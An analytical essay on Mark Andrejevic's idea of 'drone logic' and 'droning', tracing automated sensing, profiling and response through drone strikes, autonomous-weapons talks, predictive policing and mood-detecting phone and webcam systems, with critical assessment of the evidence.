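# Mark Andrejevic on drones and the "droning" of experience

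## What Andrejevic means by a drone

Mark Andrejevic is a media scholar who writes about surveillance and interactive media. In a few talks, articles and chapters from 2014 to 2016, he used the drone as a model for digital surveillance in general, giving the word a much wider sense than it has in aviation. He uses "drone" to mean any networked sensor joined to software that interprets its readings and to some automated reaction. The armed aircraft of recent wars are the most visible example, but a drone need not fly, and a smartphone can count. He calls the combination of sensing, analysis and response "drone logic", and the spread of that logic into an activity such as shopping, policing or communication "droning".

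Andrejevic studied television and the web before turning to drones. *Reality TV* (2004) was about the work of being watched, *iSpy* (2007) about surveillance through interactive media, and *Infoglut* (2013) about how too much information affects the way people think and know. He taught at the University of Iowa, spent several years at the University of Queensland, and moved to Pomona College in California in 2014. He later became a professor at Monash University in Australia, where he supervises graduate students on topics that include drones.

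### The drone writings

The group began with two conference papers from May 2014, both listed in Andrejevic's curriculum vitae (Andrejevic, 2014). He gave "Becoming Drones: Smart Phone Probes and Distributed Sensing," which treats the phone as a probe, at the International Communication Association's convention in Seattle. It became a chapter of the collection *Locative Media* in 2015. He presented "Defining the Sensor Society" in Queensland with Mark Burdon, a legal scholar there, and *Television & New Media* published it online in 2014 and in print a year later. This second paper moves from the single device to a whole society whose everyday equipment gathers data.

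Andrejevic next gave the fullest account of drone logic in *The Droning of Experience* (2015). He defines the term, applies it to software that infers people's moods, and asks what "experience" can mean once sensors are supposed to have it. His chapter "Theorizing Drones and Droning Theory" (2016) separates the logic entirely from the aircraft, using examples from security to education. It defends the importance of desire, language and subjectivity against forms of decision-making that leave them out.

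### Four functions

In the 2015 article Andrejevic describes the drone, broadly construed, as "a distributed sensor equipped with automated data analysis and response capabilities". "Distributed" here means that the sensor is one of many spread over an area and linked by a network. He divides the promise of such a device into four functions. To illustrate these, suppose a supermarket fits each of its two hundred trolleys with a screen on the handle and a small unit that records the trolley's position and the weight of its contents.

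The units extend and multiply the senses. A manager standing at the end of an aisle sees only that aisle, while the trolleys send data from two hundred places at once. They also detect events a manager would miss, such as a shopper putting a jar in a trolley and taking it out eleven seconds later.

Drones also saturate time and space with sensing. They record everywhere at all hours, so nobody has to decide in advance which places and times are worth watching. Andrejevic gives the example of photographing entire cities around the clock. Someone who later becomes interested in a particular moment can go back and find it.

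Saturation produces more data than staff could look through. Two hundred trolleys, each taking one reading a second, produce 8.64 million readings in a twelve-hour day. The system therefore automates sense-making as well, using software to search the readings for regularities. It might find that shoppers who pass the coffee twice without stopping usually leave without coffee unless the price drops. The software can find such a pattern without explaining why shoppers behave this way. Andrejevic calls this kind of knowledge "post-comprehension".

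Finally, the system automates the response. When a shopper returns to the coffee, a discount appears on the trolley's screen because the shopper's path through the shop fits a profile. No employee chooses the shopper, and the system doesn't need a name. Andrejevic sees the same procedure in the "signature strike", a drone attack on people whose behaviour fits a pattern and whose identities may be unknown.

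Many familiar technologies have only some of these functions. A shop camera that records to tape for a guard to check in the evening has reach and perhaps saturation. Trolleys that generate a weekly report for head office have every function except an automated response. Even the military drone only partly meets the definition, since a human crew decides when to fire. Andrejevic seems aware of this, as he used the more careful phrase "quasi-automated response" in the abstract for a talk at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The definition is best read as a description of where several technologies are heading, with the aircraft as the best-known example.

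In the talk abstract, Andrejevic also claims that interactivity is becoming passive. In the 2000s, people used "interactive" media by voting for a contestant, posting a comment or clicking on a link. They may not have known what happened to the information, but they knew they had sent it. Shoppers in the invented supermarket send information by pushing a trolley. The exchange still runs in both directions, since the shop collects data and the shopper receives a discount, but the shopper has not deliberately communicated anything. "Passive" describes how people supply the data, so even a marathon runner with a phone strapped to one arm is passive in this sense.

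People still communicate deliberately, but systems such as the mood-sensing phones Andrejevic discusses also record when, how often and to whom they write. Whether the share of data collected passively is growing is an empirical question, and he offers cases more than measurements. There is a hint in *Detection devices* (2014), a short article for general readers in The Conversation, where Burdon and Andrejevic put the world's output of data at about 2.5 quintillion bytes a day and Facebook's part of it at 500 terabytes. By those figures, the largest site for deliberate sharing accounted for one byte in five thousand. They add that sensors generate much of the total automatically, but they don't give a figure.

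### The drone, the database and the sensor society

Andrejevic thinks that critics of data collection, who had mostly pictured it as a database, overlooked the equipment that gathers the data. One reason he gives is that sensors are so varied and scattered that it is hard to imagine them as one thing. The other is that writers on digital life had grown fond of the immaterial, as the words "cyberspace" and "cloud" show. The image of a cloud hides the fact that somebody owns the equipment and pays to power it. A drone is a machine that somebody bought and sent out, so picturing one makes it natural to ask who did so and why.

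Andrejevic had other reasons for choosing the drone. It revived an old enthusiasm for jet packs and rocket ships, which he thinks helps explain why it caught the public imagination so quickly. In the UCSB abstract he adds that it is a visible and controversial case, and that it suggests how far a military style of rationalisation has entered daily life. This last reason implies that the style spread from the armed forces to civilian life. But Garrett and McCosker (2017), in *Non-human Sensing*, point out that military drone technology sometimes draws on consumer research, which moves faster. Military and commercial uses may therefore resemble each other without one having come from the other.

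The wider setting for the drone is the "sensor society", which Burdon and Andrejevic define in The Conversation as a society that demands the collection, storage and later use of all the data its sensors produce. Those data also help engineers develop more sensors. People mostly do not notice the sensors in the things they use, and they cannot foresee what a reading will turn out to mean. In one of the article's examples, Evolv, a company that mined data for recruiters, found that workers who used a browser they had installed themselves, such as Chrome, tended to perform better and stay longer than workers who used the one that came with the computer. A job applicant might therefore be rejected because of their browser and never learn why.

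Drone logic and the sensor society are overlapping but distinct ideas. The browser case involves collection and analysis, but a human recruiter could still make the decision, whereas drone logic adds an automated response. The ideas also differ over storage. Keeping everything in case it proves useful is central to the sensor society, and this requires databases, servers and high-speed networks. The image of a drone tends to obscure these, because a quadcopter is easier to picture than the data centre behind it. Andrejevic therefore needs both ideas to account for the whole infrastructure.

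In *The Future of Critique*, an interview (Sylvia and Andrejevic, 2016), Andrejevic explains why he treats the infrastructure as a question of power rather than privacy. He says that privacy belongs to individuals and that it is hard to say what a collective privacy would be. Thinking in terms of power lets people ask which groups lose out and whether those groups share an interest in doing something about it. The people he had interviewed for his research did not much mind if a company knew what they had looked at online. He worries more about systems of collection, analysis and response that the people being monitored do not control, and about decisions on jobs, schools and health care made for reasons those people cannot discover.

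### Two contemporaries, and an objection

The philosopher Robin James used "drone" as a verb seven months before the Seattle paper. James's Cyborgology post, *Drones, Sound, and Super-Panoptic Surveillance* (2013), replied to a colleague who held that watching is what makes a machine a drone. James agreed that the activity matters more than the machine, but denied that the activity is mainly watching.

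James separates two types of surveillance. "The gaze" is the type in Michel Foucault's account of the panopticon, a prison where inmates learn to police themselves because they may be watched at any moment. "The drone" works more like a sound. People in Pakistan seldom saw the American aircraft above them but could hear the buzz, and James, drawing on an essay by Nasser Hussain, describes the constant fear it produced. People live in this fear whether or not they absorb the watcher's point of view. James extends the idea to data, describing droning as a process that collects information about people, sorts them into profiles using risk-management algorithms, and shapes the circumstances that lead them to fit the right profile or the wrong one. Her examples include credit and health insurance. James adds that the drone supplements the gaze rather than replacing it.

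James and Andrejevic both extend the term "drone" beyond the aircraft, and both treat profiling as central. They differ over where people feel the drone's power. For Andrejevic, they feel it mainly in the response, at the end of a chain they may never notice. For James, they can feel it from the system's presence alone, before any missile strike or refusal of credit. The supermarket shoppers hear no buzz, so James's account of profiling fits them well, but the account of terror does not. Anyone who applies the term to a supermarket as well as to Waziristan should specify which part of the account they mean.

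The media scholar Anthony McCosker instead asked what is peculiar to the flying machine. His *Drone Media* (2015) cites "Becoming Drones" but argues that a drone differs from both the fixed surveillance camera and the camera phone in its "motility", its power to move itself up, down and sideways. Because of this, a drone can look over a fence or fall on somebody. American regulators required hobbyists to keep their drones below 400 feet and within sight. Protesters in Turkey, Thailand and Hong Kong used camera drones to get round official attempts to conceal what was happening.

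McCosker's point supports the obvious objection that Andrejevic's definition, by covering phones, loses what is distinctive about drones. Drones raise questions about airspace, crashes and the view from above that phones do not. The definition is also oddly narrow. When a protester steers a simple quadcopter by hand and watches the pictures live, there is hardly any automated analysis or response, and so very little drone logic.

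Andrejevic's texts contain a fair reply to the objection that phones do not fly. He opens the UCSB abstract by saying that the talk is not about drones "per se". In the interview with Sylvia and Andrejevic, he uses almost the same words about his early work on reality television, which did not much interest him in itself. He had taken from the philosopher Theodor Adorno the idea that nobody can grasp a society whole, but that close study of one detail may help us understand it. Reality television was one such detail, and the drone seems to be another. On this reading, he was never classifying aircraft, and the objection misses his purpose.

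Andrejevic characterizes the drone as a physical object by its mobility and small size, which make it an efficient probe that is always on. A sensor can fly to where things happen, or people can carry it there. He uses the term "self-droning" for turning humans into networked sensing devices. A phone's owner, like the shopper pushing the trolley, supplies the movement that a quadcopter gets from its rotors.

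Regulators offer some support for this. McCosker reports that an Australian parliamentary inquiry into drones began from a passage in which the country's Information Commissioner named aerial drones and Google Glass, a wearable computer with a camera, together as technologies of concern. The Commissioner saw the same privacy problem in both, although Google Glass does not fly. McCosker's later work also gives sensing more weight. Garrett and McCosker write that seeing defines the drone as much as flying does, and they describe a consumer model, the DJI Mavic, which detects obstacles, recognises objects and steers around them or follows them. The Mavic's flight is itself a loop of sensing, analysis and response.

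The reply leaves two difficulties. The first is that people can choose to leave their phones at home but have no such choice about someone else's quadcopter. Andrejevic could answer that the choice is limited when people don't know what their phones record, but a limited choice is still different from none. The second is that the word "response" has to cover both a discount on coffee and a missile. Much of the alarm in the word "drone" comes from missiles, so Andrejevic has to show separately that whatever he establishes about them also applies to discounts.

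## Drone strikes and predictive policing

According to İşcen's *Forensic Aesthetics for Militarized Drone Strikes*, the United States began its overseas drone strikes in October 2001. Their number rose sharply under Barack Obama as signature strikes, which don't require knowing the targets' names, became more common. Analysts tracked the behaviour of groups of adult men, their "pattern of life", and compared it with behaviour that the military associated with terrorism; a match could be enough for a strike. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, on whom İşcen draws, describes a shift from targeting combatants to targeting suspected militants, whom the military could attack for something they had not yet done.

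Many privacy rules protect "personally identifiable information", such as a name, address or identity number. Andrejevic concludes from signature strikes that this category is "vexed", because such rules do little for people whom analysts can target without knowing their names. An agency could delete every name from its files and still carry out the same strike. But analysts need data to build a profile of a militant's behaviour, and they often start with people they have already identified. Rules on identifiable data could therefore limit the making of a profile, even if they can't limit its use on strangers.

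Drone crews also use phones to find particular people, which Andrejevic treats as a separate practice. Analysts begin with a name on a list, link it to a phone, and use the phone's signals to estimate where the person is. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, calls an attack based on this method a "personality strike". Identity matters a great deal in these strikes, and a phone number is the sort of information that privacy rules cover. A whistleblower whom Fitzgerald quotes said that analysts sometimes followed a phone for months, believing it was a wanted man's, before finding out that it belonged to his mother. Signature strikes go wrong when innocent behaviour fits the pattern. Fitzgerald's example is a wedding caravan that looked like a convoy of militants.

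### The comparison with marketing

As in a signature strike, the supermarket could target its discount using a profile without a name. Andrejevic finds the same procedure throughout targeted marketing. The targets cannot inspect the profile, and nobody has to ask about their motives. These similarities support his point about privacy, because both kinds of targeting would still largely work if names were removed.

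The comparison is weaker when it comes to mistakes. Weak profiles are useful in marketing because errors there do little harm. Suppose a profile is right about one person in fifty. An advertiser who uses it to show running shoes to 10,000 people sells 200 pairs, which may well pay for the campaign, and the other 9,800 people lose a moment's attention. A commander who used an equally weak profile to attack fifty people would kill forty-nine by mistake.

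Advertisers can also learn from their errors because they see when an advert fails to sell shoes, whereas armed forces may never find out about theirs. In 2015 the security scholar Christine Fair defended the American drone programme on Al Jazeera by arguing that nobody knew who had been targeted or killed, and that the available tools could not establish it. Fitzgerald quotes this as an example of treating ignorance as a technical limitation when it might have been a reason to stop.

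Fitzgerald accepts much of Andrejevic's account but disagrees with his description of data mining as probabilistic. Drawing on the geographer Louise Amoore, Fitzgerald argues that security agencies act on what is possible more than on what is probable, since even an unlikely attack could be catastrophic. This lowers the standard of evidence where mistakes do the most harm. The comparison with marketing is then a warning that armed forces may come to tolerate error as advertisers do, though it doesn't show that marketing and drone strikes raise the same moral problem.

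### Law without a judge

In most of these cases a human crew still decides to fire. A lethal autonomous weapon would select and attack its targets without a human decision at that moment. Andrejevic writes that such a weapon would be "trying, sentencing, condemning and executing all at once", and compares it to a law that applies itself. Somebody has to judge whether an ordinary law covers a particular case. If a town bans weapons from its market, an officer or a court has to decide whether a butcher's knife counts. The designers of an autonomous weapon have to settle such questions in advance, and the machine then carries out their answers.

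Andrejevic thinks that people who want such weapons regard human judgement as friction that slows the system down. He sees the same attitude in *The Road Ahead*, the 1995 book in which Bill Gates imagined a "friction-free" capitalism. Gates expected software agents to search for products and prices on a consumer's behalf. Andrejevic adds that the agents would eventually work out what the consumer wanted and supply it automatically, so that shoppers, like soldiers, would spend less time hesitating.

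Researchers working on "cortically coupled" computer vision showed analysts drone footage or satellite photographs faster than they could consciously take in, and used electrodes to record which images their brains reacted to. The researchers reported that this at least tripled the speed of a search. Analysts remained part of the system, but they no longer had to think about an image before the system could use their reaction to it.

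The parallel with Gates is more persuasive about what designers want than about what friction does for everyone else. A shopper may be glad to stop comparing prices and can usually return an unwanted purchase, but someone in the path of a weapon benefits from a commander's hesitation and cannot undo the result. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine could do less harm than a frightened soldier because it would be less emotional and more selective. Andrejevic quotes this argument but largely mocks it. His analogy with law cannot settle whether they are right, because that depends on how such weapons perform.

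### The talks in late 2026

Andrejevic began his 2015 article with a United Nations official urging governments to ban autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. In November 2026, governments still had not agreed on binding rules. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Activists said that armed forces had already used drones able to strike independently in a few conflicts, although the drones had not been widely deployed.

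Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft's wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States, though the account of the last hours mainly concerns Russian objections.

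The United States and China reportedly reached a separate understanding that month, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television the next day that the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that used AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The word "major" could leave smaller strikes outside the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It is also unclear what a person would have to do to count as "involved".

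### From deterrence to preemption

Andrejevic (2017), in *To Preempt a Thief*, connects drone warfare to policing through preemption, which means acting on a predicted event just before it happens. He contrasts preemption with Cold War deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union planned and simulated a nuclear war in great detail, and each hoped that the prospect of retaliation would stop the other from starting one. Deterrence assumes an opponent who understands the threat and can weigh the consequences. Preemption does not assume this and aims to strike before the opponent can act. Andrejevic thinks drones encourage preemption because they let a state attack from a distance at little risk to its own forces.

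Preemption also differs from prevention, which tries to change the conditions that produce violence or crime. Andrejevic illustrates the difference with a 2015 interview in which the journalist Amy Goodman asked Senator Barbara Boxer about the causes of the Islamic State's rise. Boxer replied that she would leave root causes to Goodman, because her people were under threat and she was going to act. Andrejevic takes this to show how urgency can postpone political questions indefinitely. The interview does show a politician refusing such a question, but politicians did this long before drones existed.

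Andrejevic sees a similar change in American policing after the attacks of September 2001. A federal grant programme that had supported community crime prevention lost much of its funding, and in 2004 the government replaced it with one focused on equipment and training. Police in Santa Cruz, California, told reporters about an officer who had eaten lunch in a car park because a computer had put it on that shift's list. The officer saw two women trying to break into cars and arrested them. The software may have helped put police in the right place, but it did not address why people there broke into cars.

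Andrejevic develops the contrast through Foucault's panopticon, where the guard can leave the tower because the inmates only need to believe that someone might be there. Police do the same when they park a patrol car with a uniformed mannequin inside. Preemptive monitoring reverses these requirements. People don't need to know about it, because it doesn't depend on them behaving better, but it has to cover as much as possible, because a threat could appear anywhere. Gus Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that the agency tried to "collect everything and hang on to it forever".

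### PredPol, HunchLab and the heat list

PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crimes will occur, is Andrejevic's main policing case. Its chief scientist, George Mohler, said that some of its models came from research on earthquake aftershocks. These models are called self-exciting point processes, because each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. In a simple version, the expected rate at time *t* is

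λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

where μ is the normal background rate, the *tᵢ* are the times of earlier events, and *g* is the extra risk from each one, which fades as time passes. Suppose a city block normally has 0.2 burglaries a week, and each burglary adds 0.1 to the expected number in the following week and 0.05 in the week after that. A block with one burglary last week and another the week before would have an expected 0.35 this week. Adding distance to the formula lets the risk spread to nearby blocks, and the police can send patrols to the places with the highest totals.

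Andrejevic objects to the comparison with earthquakes because he thinks the model treats criminals much as if they, too, could not explain themselves or change their minds. Jeff Brantingham, the anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who helped to develop PredPol, gave this objection some support by saying that "crime is just a physical process". But the equation does not depend on that belief. It describes when and where crimes cluster, and a criminologist could still ask why. A burglar might, for example, return to a street because the neighbours have the same locks as the first house he broke into.

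PredPol is also a poor example of total monitoring. Andrejevic acknowledges that predictive policing relied largely on past crime records, and those leave out most of what people do. These records also depend on where officers spend their time, so a forecast based on them can send patrols back to places police already watch closely. The response is not automated either, since an officer has to drive to the predicted location and decide what to do.

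HunchLab, a rival program, comes closer to what Andrejevic fears. It combined crime records with population density, the locations of bars, churches and schools, the dates of home games, and the phases of the moon. Its users found fewer aggravated assaults in Chicago on windy days and more car thefts near schools in Philadelphia, and police could act on either pattern without knowing the reason for it.

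Chicago's "heat list", by contrast, named about 400 people whom the police department considered most likely to be involved in violent crime, based on arrest and conviction records and information about their contacts. An officer visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, to warn him that the police were watching. Andrejevic recognises that this was close to the panopticon, because the warning was supposed to make McDaniel behave. It was also the opposite of a signature strike, because the police knew who McDaniel was and told him that they did. Andrejevic's cases therefore show new methods of prediction used alongside old methods of discipline.

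Andrejevic's best evidence that PredPol reduced crime is a Los Angeles trial, which he cites from a UCLA press release. The researchers compared patrols that followed the program with patrols that followed human analysts' choices. They credited the program with 4.3 fewer crimes a week, a fall of 7.4 percent, and the analysts with two fewer crimes a week in each police division. By these figures, the program's advantage was a little over two crimes a week. The program's results imply a baseline of about 58 crimes a week, which would make the analysts' reduction about 3.4 percent.

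The baseline was an estimate of how many crimes would have happened without the patrols. Nobody can observe that number, so the result depends partly on how well the researchers estimated it, and Andrejevic gives no margin of error. The researchers were also behind PredPol, a for-profit company that sold its software to police departments by promising to reduce crime, so they had an interest in the outcome. The figures may still be right, but they are weak support for his remark that predictive policing was an "apparent success". His main argument does not depend on that success, since he would object that even software that worked perfectly directed attention away from the causes of crime.

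### The people behind the machines

Andrejevic often writes as if automation were steadily removing people from these systems, but the evidence from drone warfare is more mixed. İşcen points out that drones regularly crash or hit civilians, and that each strike depends on crews, analysts, ground stations and communications that suffer from noise and delay. The historian Katherine Chandler, whose work İşcen discusses, similarly found that the makers of the Firebee, a jet-powered target drone of the Cold War, presented it as an automaton although it could not operate without people.

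Fitzgerald describes some of this work through Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst who served at Bagram airbase in Afghanistan in 2013 and later went to prison for leaking documents about the drone programme. Hale used phone data collected by drones to help locate people on the kill list. The military needed these data partly because its sensors did not cover everything. As American forces left their bases, drones had to fly further to reach their targets and had less time to hover over them, a problem commanders called the "tyranny of distance".

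According to a leaked Pentagon report that the journalist Jeremy Scahill published in 2015, nearly 90 percent of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets. A strike on a chosen person could therefore kill mostly other people. The figure is not a count of civilians, since some of the dead may have been fighters the military had not been looking for.

Israel's war in Gaza is a harder case for anyone reassured by a human presence. Fitzgerald relies on reports in the Israeli magazine *+972*, whose journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed people with knowledge of the targeting. They said a system called Habsora identified buildings and other structures to bomb, while another, Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Lavender's developers had trained it on data about known members of these groups,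 so it used a general pattern to list particular individuals. This combines the logic of the signature strike with that of the personality strike.

One analyst told the magazine that he spent about twenty seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside, because the model relied on a list of residents from before the war. The Israeli military replied that its systems were only tools to help analysts identify targets. The sources and the military agree that a person took part. An analyst with twenty seconds might satisfy Bessent's description of human involvement, but could hardly have investigated the case. This supports Andrejevic's idea of judgement as friction better than a fully automatic weapon would, because the analyst was still present but had little time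 to judge.

Such errors do not refute Andrejevic's argument, because he describes what people try to build and how they justify it, and a faulty system can still spread. Fitzgerald argues that developers and armed forces treat each failure as a bug to fix, and therefore as a reason for further development. İşcen goes further and regards the mistargeting of civilians as intrinsic to drone warfare, a problem that better equipment could not remove. Andrejevic makes a slightly different argument in *To Preempt a Thief*, where he warns of a "self-reinforcing spiral of preemption" in which governments do not address the causes of violence, violence continues, and they respond with more surveillance.

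If both success and failure lead to more monitoring, it is hard to see what could count against this argument. A clear counterexample would be an institution that abandoned such a system because of its failings, and policing has produced some candidates. Chicago retired its heat list in 2019. In 2020 Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, and the city council in Santa Cruz voted to ban predictive policing, the sort of public decision that Andrejevic thought preemption would crowd out. Military programmes have proved harder to stop. After protests by its employees, Google cancelled its contract for Project Maven, an American effort to find targets with machine learning. As Fitzgerald reports, Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft continued to support the project, and the United States later used it to target airstrikes against the Houthis in Yemen.

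## Phones, apps and homes as sensors

Andrejevic's most literal example of self-droning is the "cortically coupled" image search, which uses analysts' brain responses to pick out pictures. Paul Sajda, a bioengineer at Columbia University, developed it with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An analyst sees five to ten pictures a second while an electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp. Software searches the recording for signs of a sudden shift of attention in the second after each picture appears. It ranks the pictures by the strength of those signs, and the analyst then examines the highest-ranked ones at normal speed.

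The tripling of search speed that Andrejevic reports began as a goal. In MIT Technology Review's *Subliminal Search* (2006), Sajda said the team was "aiming to speed up [visual] search by 300 percent". Four years later, *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor* (Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues, 2010) reported a larger gain, but from a small test. Five people looked for missile sites in a single satellite image of about 450 million pixels. A computer-vision program first picked out the 40 most likely spots. The researchers mixed these with 760 other tiles and showed all 800 at five a second. With the resulting list, the volunteers found about four times as many sites per minute as they did unaided, with no more false alarms.

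The unaided searchers had neither the electrodes nor the program, so the fourfold gain is the combined effect of both. Adding the brain signals cut the program's false positives by about half.

Like Andrejevic, Edwards (2010), in *Human brain to help computers analyze images*, described the brain as reacting before the person is aware of it. But Sajda and colleagues assumed that their subjects consciously noticed the targets, and wrote that they had no evidence of unconscious processing. The system saves the time people would otherwise spend pressing a button, or studying a picture after recognising what is in it. This still supports Andrejevic's point about removing deliberation, although the analyst knows what the picture showed and makes the final check.

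The shopping version was only a proposal, in which a small wireless device would register its wearer's glance at a dress in a window and a program would suggest nearby shops with similar dresses. The laboratory system needed 64 electrodes and roughly 3,000 training pictures. It also detected attention rather than liking. Sajda and colleagues acknowledged that a picture could score highly just because it was unusual, such as one of a man with an interesting hairstyle. An ugly dress might therefore score highly even if the wearer disliked it.

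### MoodScope

Phones are more practical sensors than EEG caps because most shoppers already carry one. MoodScope, a system from Rice University and Microsoft Research Asia, inferred mood from ordinary phone use without turning on the microphone or camera. In *MoodScope* (2013), LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues followed 32 iPhone users aged 18 to 29 for two months. Most were students, and 25 of them lived in Beijing. A background program logged their text messages, emails, phone calls, app use, web browsing and location. Another app prompted them four times a day to rate how pleased and how active they felt, each on a five-point scale.

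The ratings served as the training signal. The researchers turned each person's log into proportions, such as the share of the last three days' calls that went to each frequent contact. With the previous two days' moods, this made 128 possible clues. A selection procedure kept about sixteen per person, and a linear regression gave each a weight:

estimated mood = *b₀* + *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂* + …

The *x*'s are the clues and the *b*'s are the weights. To test a personal model, the researchers left out one day, fitted the model to the other 59, and compared its estimate for the missing day with the participant's average rating that day.

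An estimate counted as accurate if it fell within half a point of that average. A model built from other people's data was accurate 66 percent of the time, and one built from two months of a participant's own data was accurate 93 percent of the time. Andrejevic, citing an earlier thesis, gives the first figure as 63 percent and attributes the rise to correcting the models over time. A new user could start with the general model and gradually add personal data, which gave 72 percent accuracy after ten days.

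Half a point is a generous margin, because most people's moods varied little. "Neutral" and "pleased" made up 78 percent of the pleasure ratings. Guessing each participant's average every day would have been right 73 percent of the time. The general model did worse than that, so any evidence that phone data helps predict mood has to come from the personalised models.

Their advantage has not held up well. In *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016) repeated the method with 27 Dutch students over six weeks. The personalised models were right 55 to 76 percent of the time, and simple benchmarks such as the student's average mood did five to nine points better. The study was shorter than the original and lacked email, browsing and location data, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers mainly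 suspected overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data. With more clues than days of data, some clues will match a person's moods by chance.

Newer methods have helped only a little. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studied 242 patients in Berlin with conditions such as depression and anxiety, using smartwatches as well as phones. The best model barely beat a guess based on each patient's average. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) applied a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to data from 133 American adults. Its typical error for negative feelings was 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.66 for guessing the average. It did not reliably reduce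 the error for positive feelings.

MoodScope remained a prototype. LiKamWa and colleagues suggested that it could improve film and music recommendations or let people share their moods automatically. They built a sharing app, which three students tried for four days, and wrote that its privacy protections were not good enough for a public release. Their participants were keen on the idea, and in Beijing all but one wanted a phone that changed with their mood. Andrejevic says that Microsoft's purpose was commercial and included marketing. LiKamWa and colleagues mention that mood shifts consumer preferences, but they describe no advertising, so the advertisement that would complete the drone logic is Andrejevic's extrapolation.

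### A timed advertisement

Suppose that a woman called Ruth has rated her moods for two months, and that her model has kept just two clues:

pleasure = 3 + 1.5 × (share of calls to her sister) − 2 × (share of app time spent on games)

In a normal week, 40 percent of Ruth's calls go to her sister and games take up 10 percent of her app time, so the estimate is 3.4. This week the shares are 10 and 30 percent, and the estimate falls to 2.55. A food-delivery company has paid to reach users whose estimate drops below 3 after nine in the evening. At five past nine, an offer for noodles appears on Ruth's phone, and she orders some.

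Andrejevic calls mood a "placeholder" in this kind of system because the company wants Ruth's order and has no interest in how she feels. It could skip mood by training the model on her past orders instead. Perhaps she orders on 2 percent of ordinary evenings, but on 6 percent of evenings that follow a few days of many games and few calls. The company would then have reason to send its offer on those evenings, whatever the explanation. Ruth may be sad, or she may be calling less because her sister is abroad and playing more because she is on a long train journey. LiKamWa and colleagues list travel and work deadlines among the things that could mislead MoodScope, since they change people's phone habits without necessarily changing their mood. The delivery company could ignore this problem and stop asking Ruth for ratings, which were the only thing she had knowingly told the system about her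 feelings.

Mood is harder to leave out when the purpose isn't to sell something. A friend who phones Ruth because an app reports that she is low needs the report to be about her mood. So does a clinic that wants to offer patients a breathing exercise at a bad moment, one of the uses Hammelrath and colleagues have in mind.

A leaked Facebook document comes closest to Ruth's advertisement. In it, according to press reports in 2017, Facebook told advertisers that it could identify when teenagers felt insecure or needed a confidence boost. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state.

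### Airports, webcams and online posts

The other mood-sensing projects on Andrejevic's list ranged from speculation to software already in use. Apple had patented a heartbeat sensor that could unlock a phone and register its owner's mood. A marketing chief at the company behind Siri's technology speculated about recommending a comedy, along with an advertising campaign, to a user who sounded sad. Some American call centres already used software that judged callers' emotions from their voices.

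Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) was a US Department of Homeland Security programme to detect "malintent", the intention to do harm. Its possible sensors included remote heart rate and breathing monitors, eye trackers, thermal cameras and audio analysis of vocal pitch. The department hoped to infer bad intentions from signs of fear and anxiety, so that security staff could identify dangerous passengers before they acted. Weinberger's *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.* reported a first round of field tests at an undisclosed site in the north-east in 2011. The data came from volunteers, according to GCN (2011). The privacy group EPIC noticed new contracting activity in 2014 and sued the department for records. This evidence shows testing, not regular use at checkpoints.

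Even an accurate version of FAST would have flagged many innocent people, because attackers are rare. If one traveller in a million planned an attack and the system judged 99 percent of people correctly, a million screenings would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the attacker. Such systems appealed partly for financial reasons. DHS's *Centralized Hostile Intent Privacy Impact Assessment* describes a related project that collected video of actors and travellers to study remote screening, which officials hoped would extend behaviour detection without a matching rise in staff costs.

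Affdex, by contrast, was a working product. Its maker, Affectiva, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used webcams to film people's faces and software to infer their reactions to what they were watching. Forbes used Affdex to gather readers' responses to advertisements on its website. Advertisers could then revise or replace an advert that failed to interest viewers, though people rather than the software usually made that decision. In 2021 the Swedish eye-tracking company Smart Eye bought Affectiva, partly for its work on monitoring drivers and passengers in cars.

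Sentiment analysis software estimates the mood of a whole population without a camera or body sensor. It collects posts from social networks, blogs and forums and scores the feeling in their words. A phone company might see that the share of hostile posts had risen from 12 to 20 percent after a price increase and respond with a discount. Andrejevic includes sentiment analysis because the software treats posts as measurements, and nobody needs to read them for what they say. The users wrote their posts deliberately but did not volunteer to have their mood measured. Sentiment analysis became an ordinary commercial service, and it can be useful even when it misjudges particular people, because some individual errors cancel out in a large total.

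Errors about individuals are a bigger problem for systems that read faces and bodies. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions and found that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Software can therefore detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong about anger. Bodily signals are also ambiguous. Fear, excitement and running to the departure gate can all raise a traveller's pulse.

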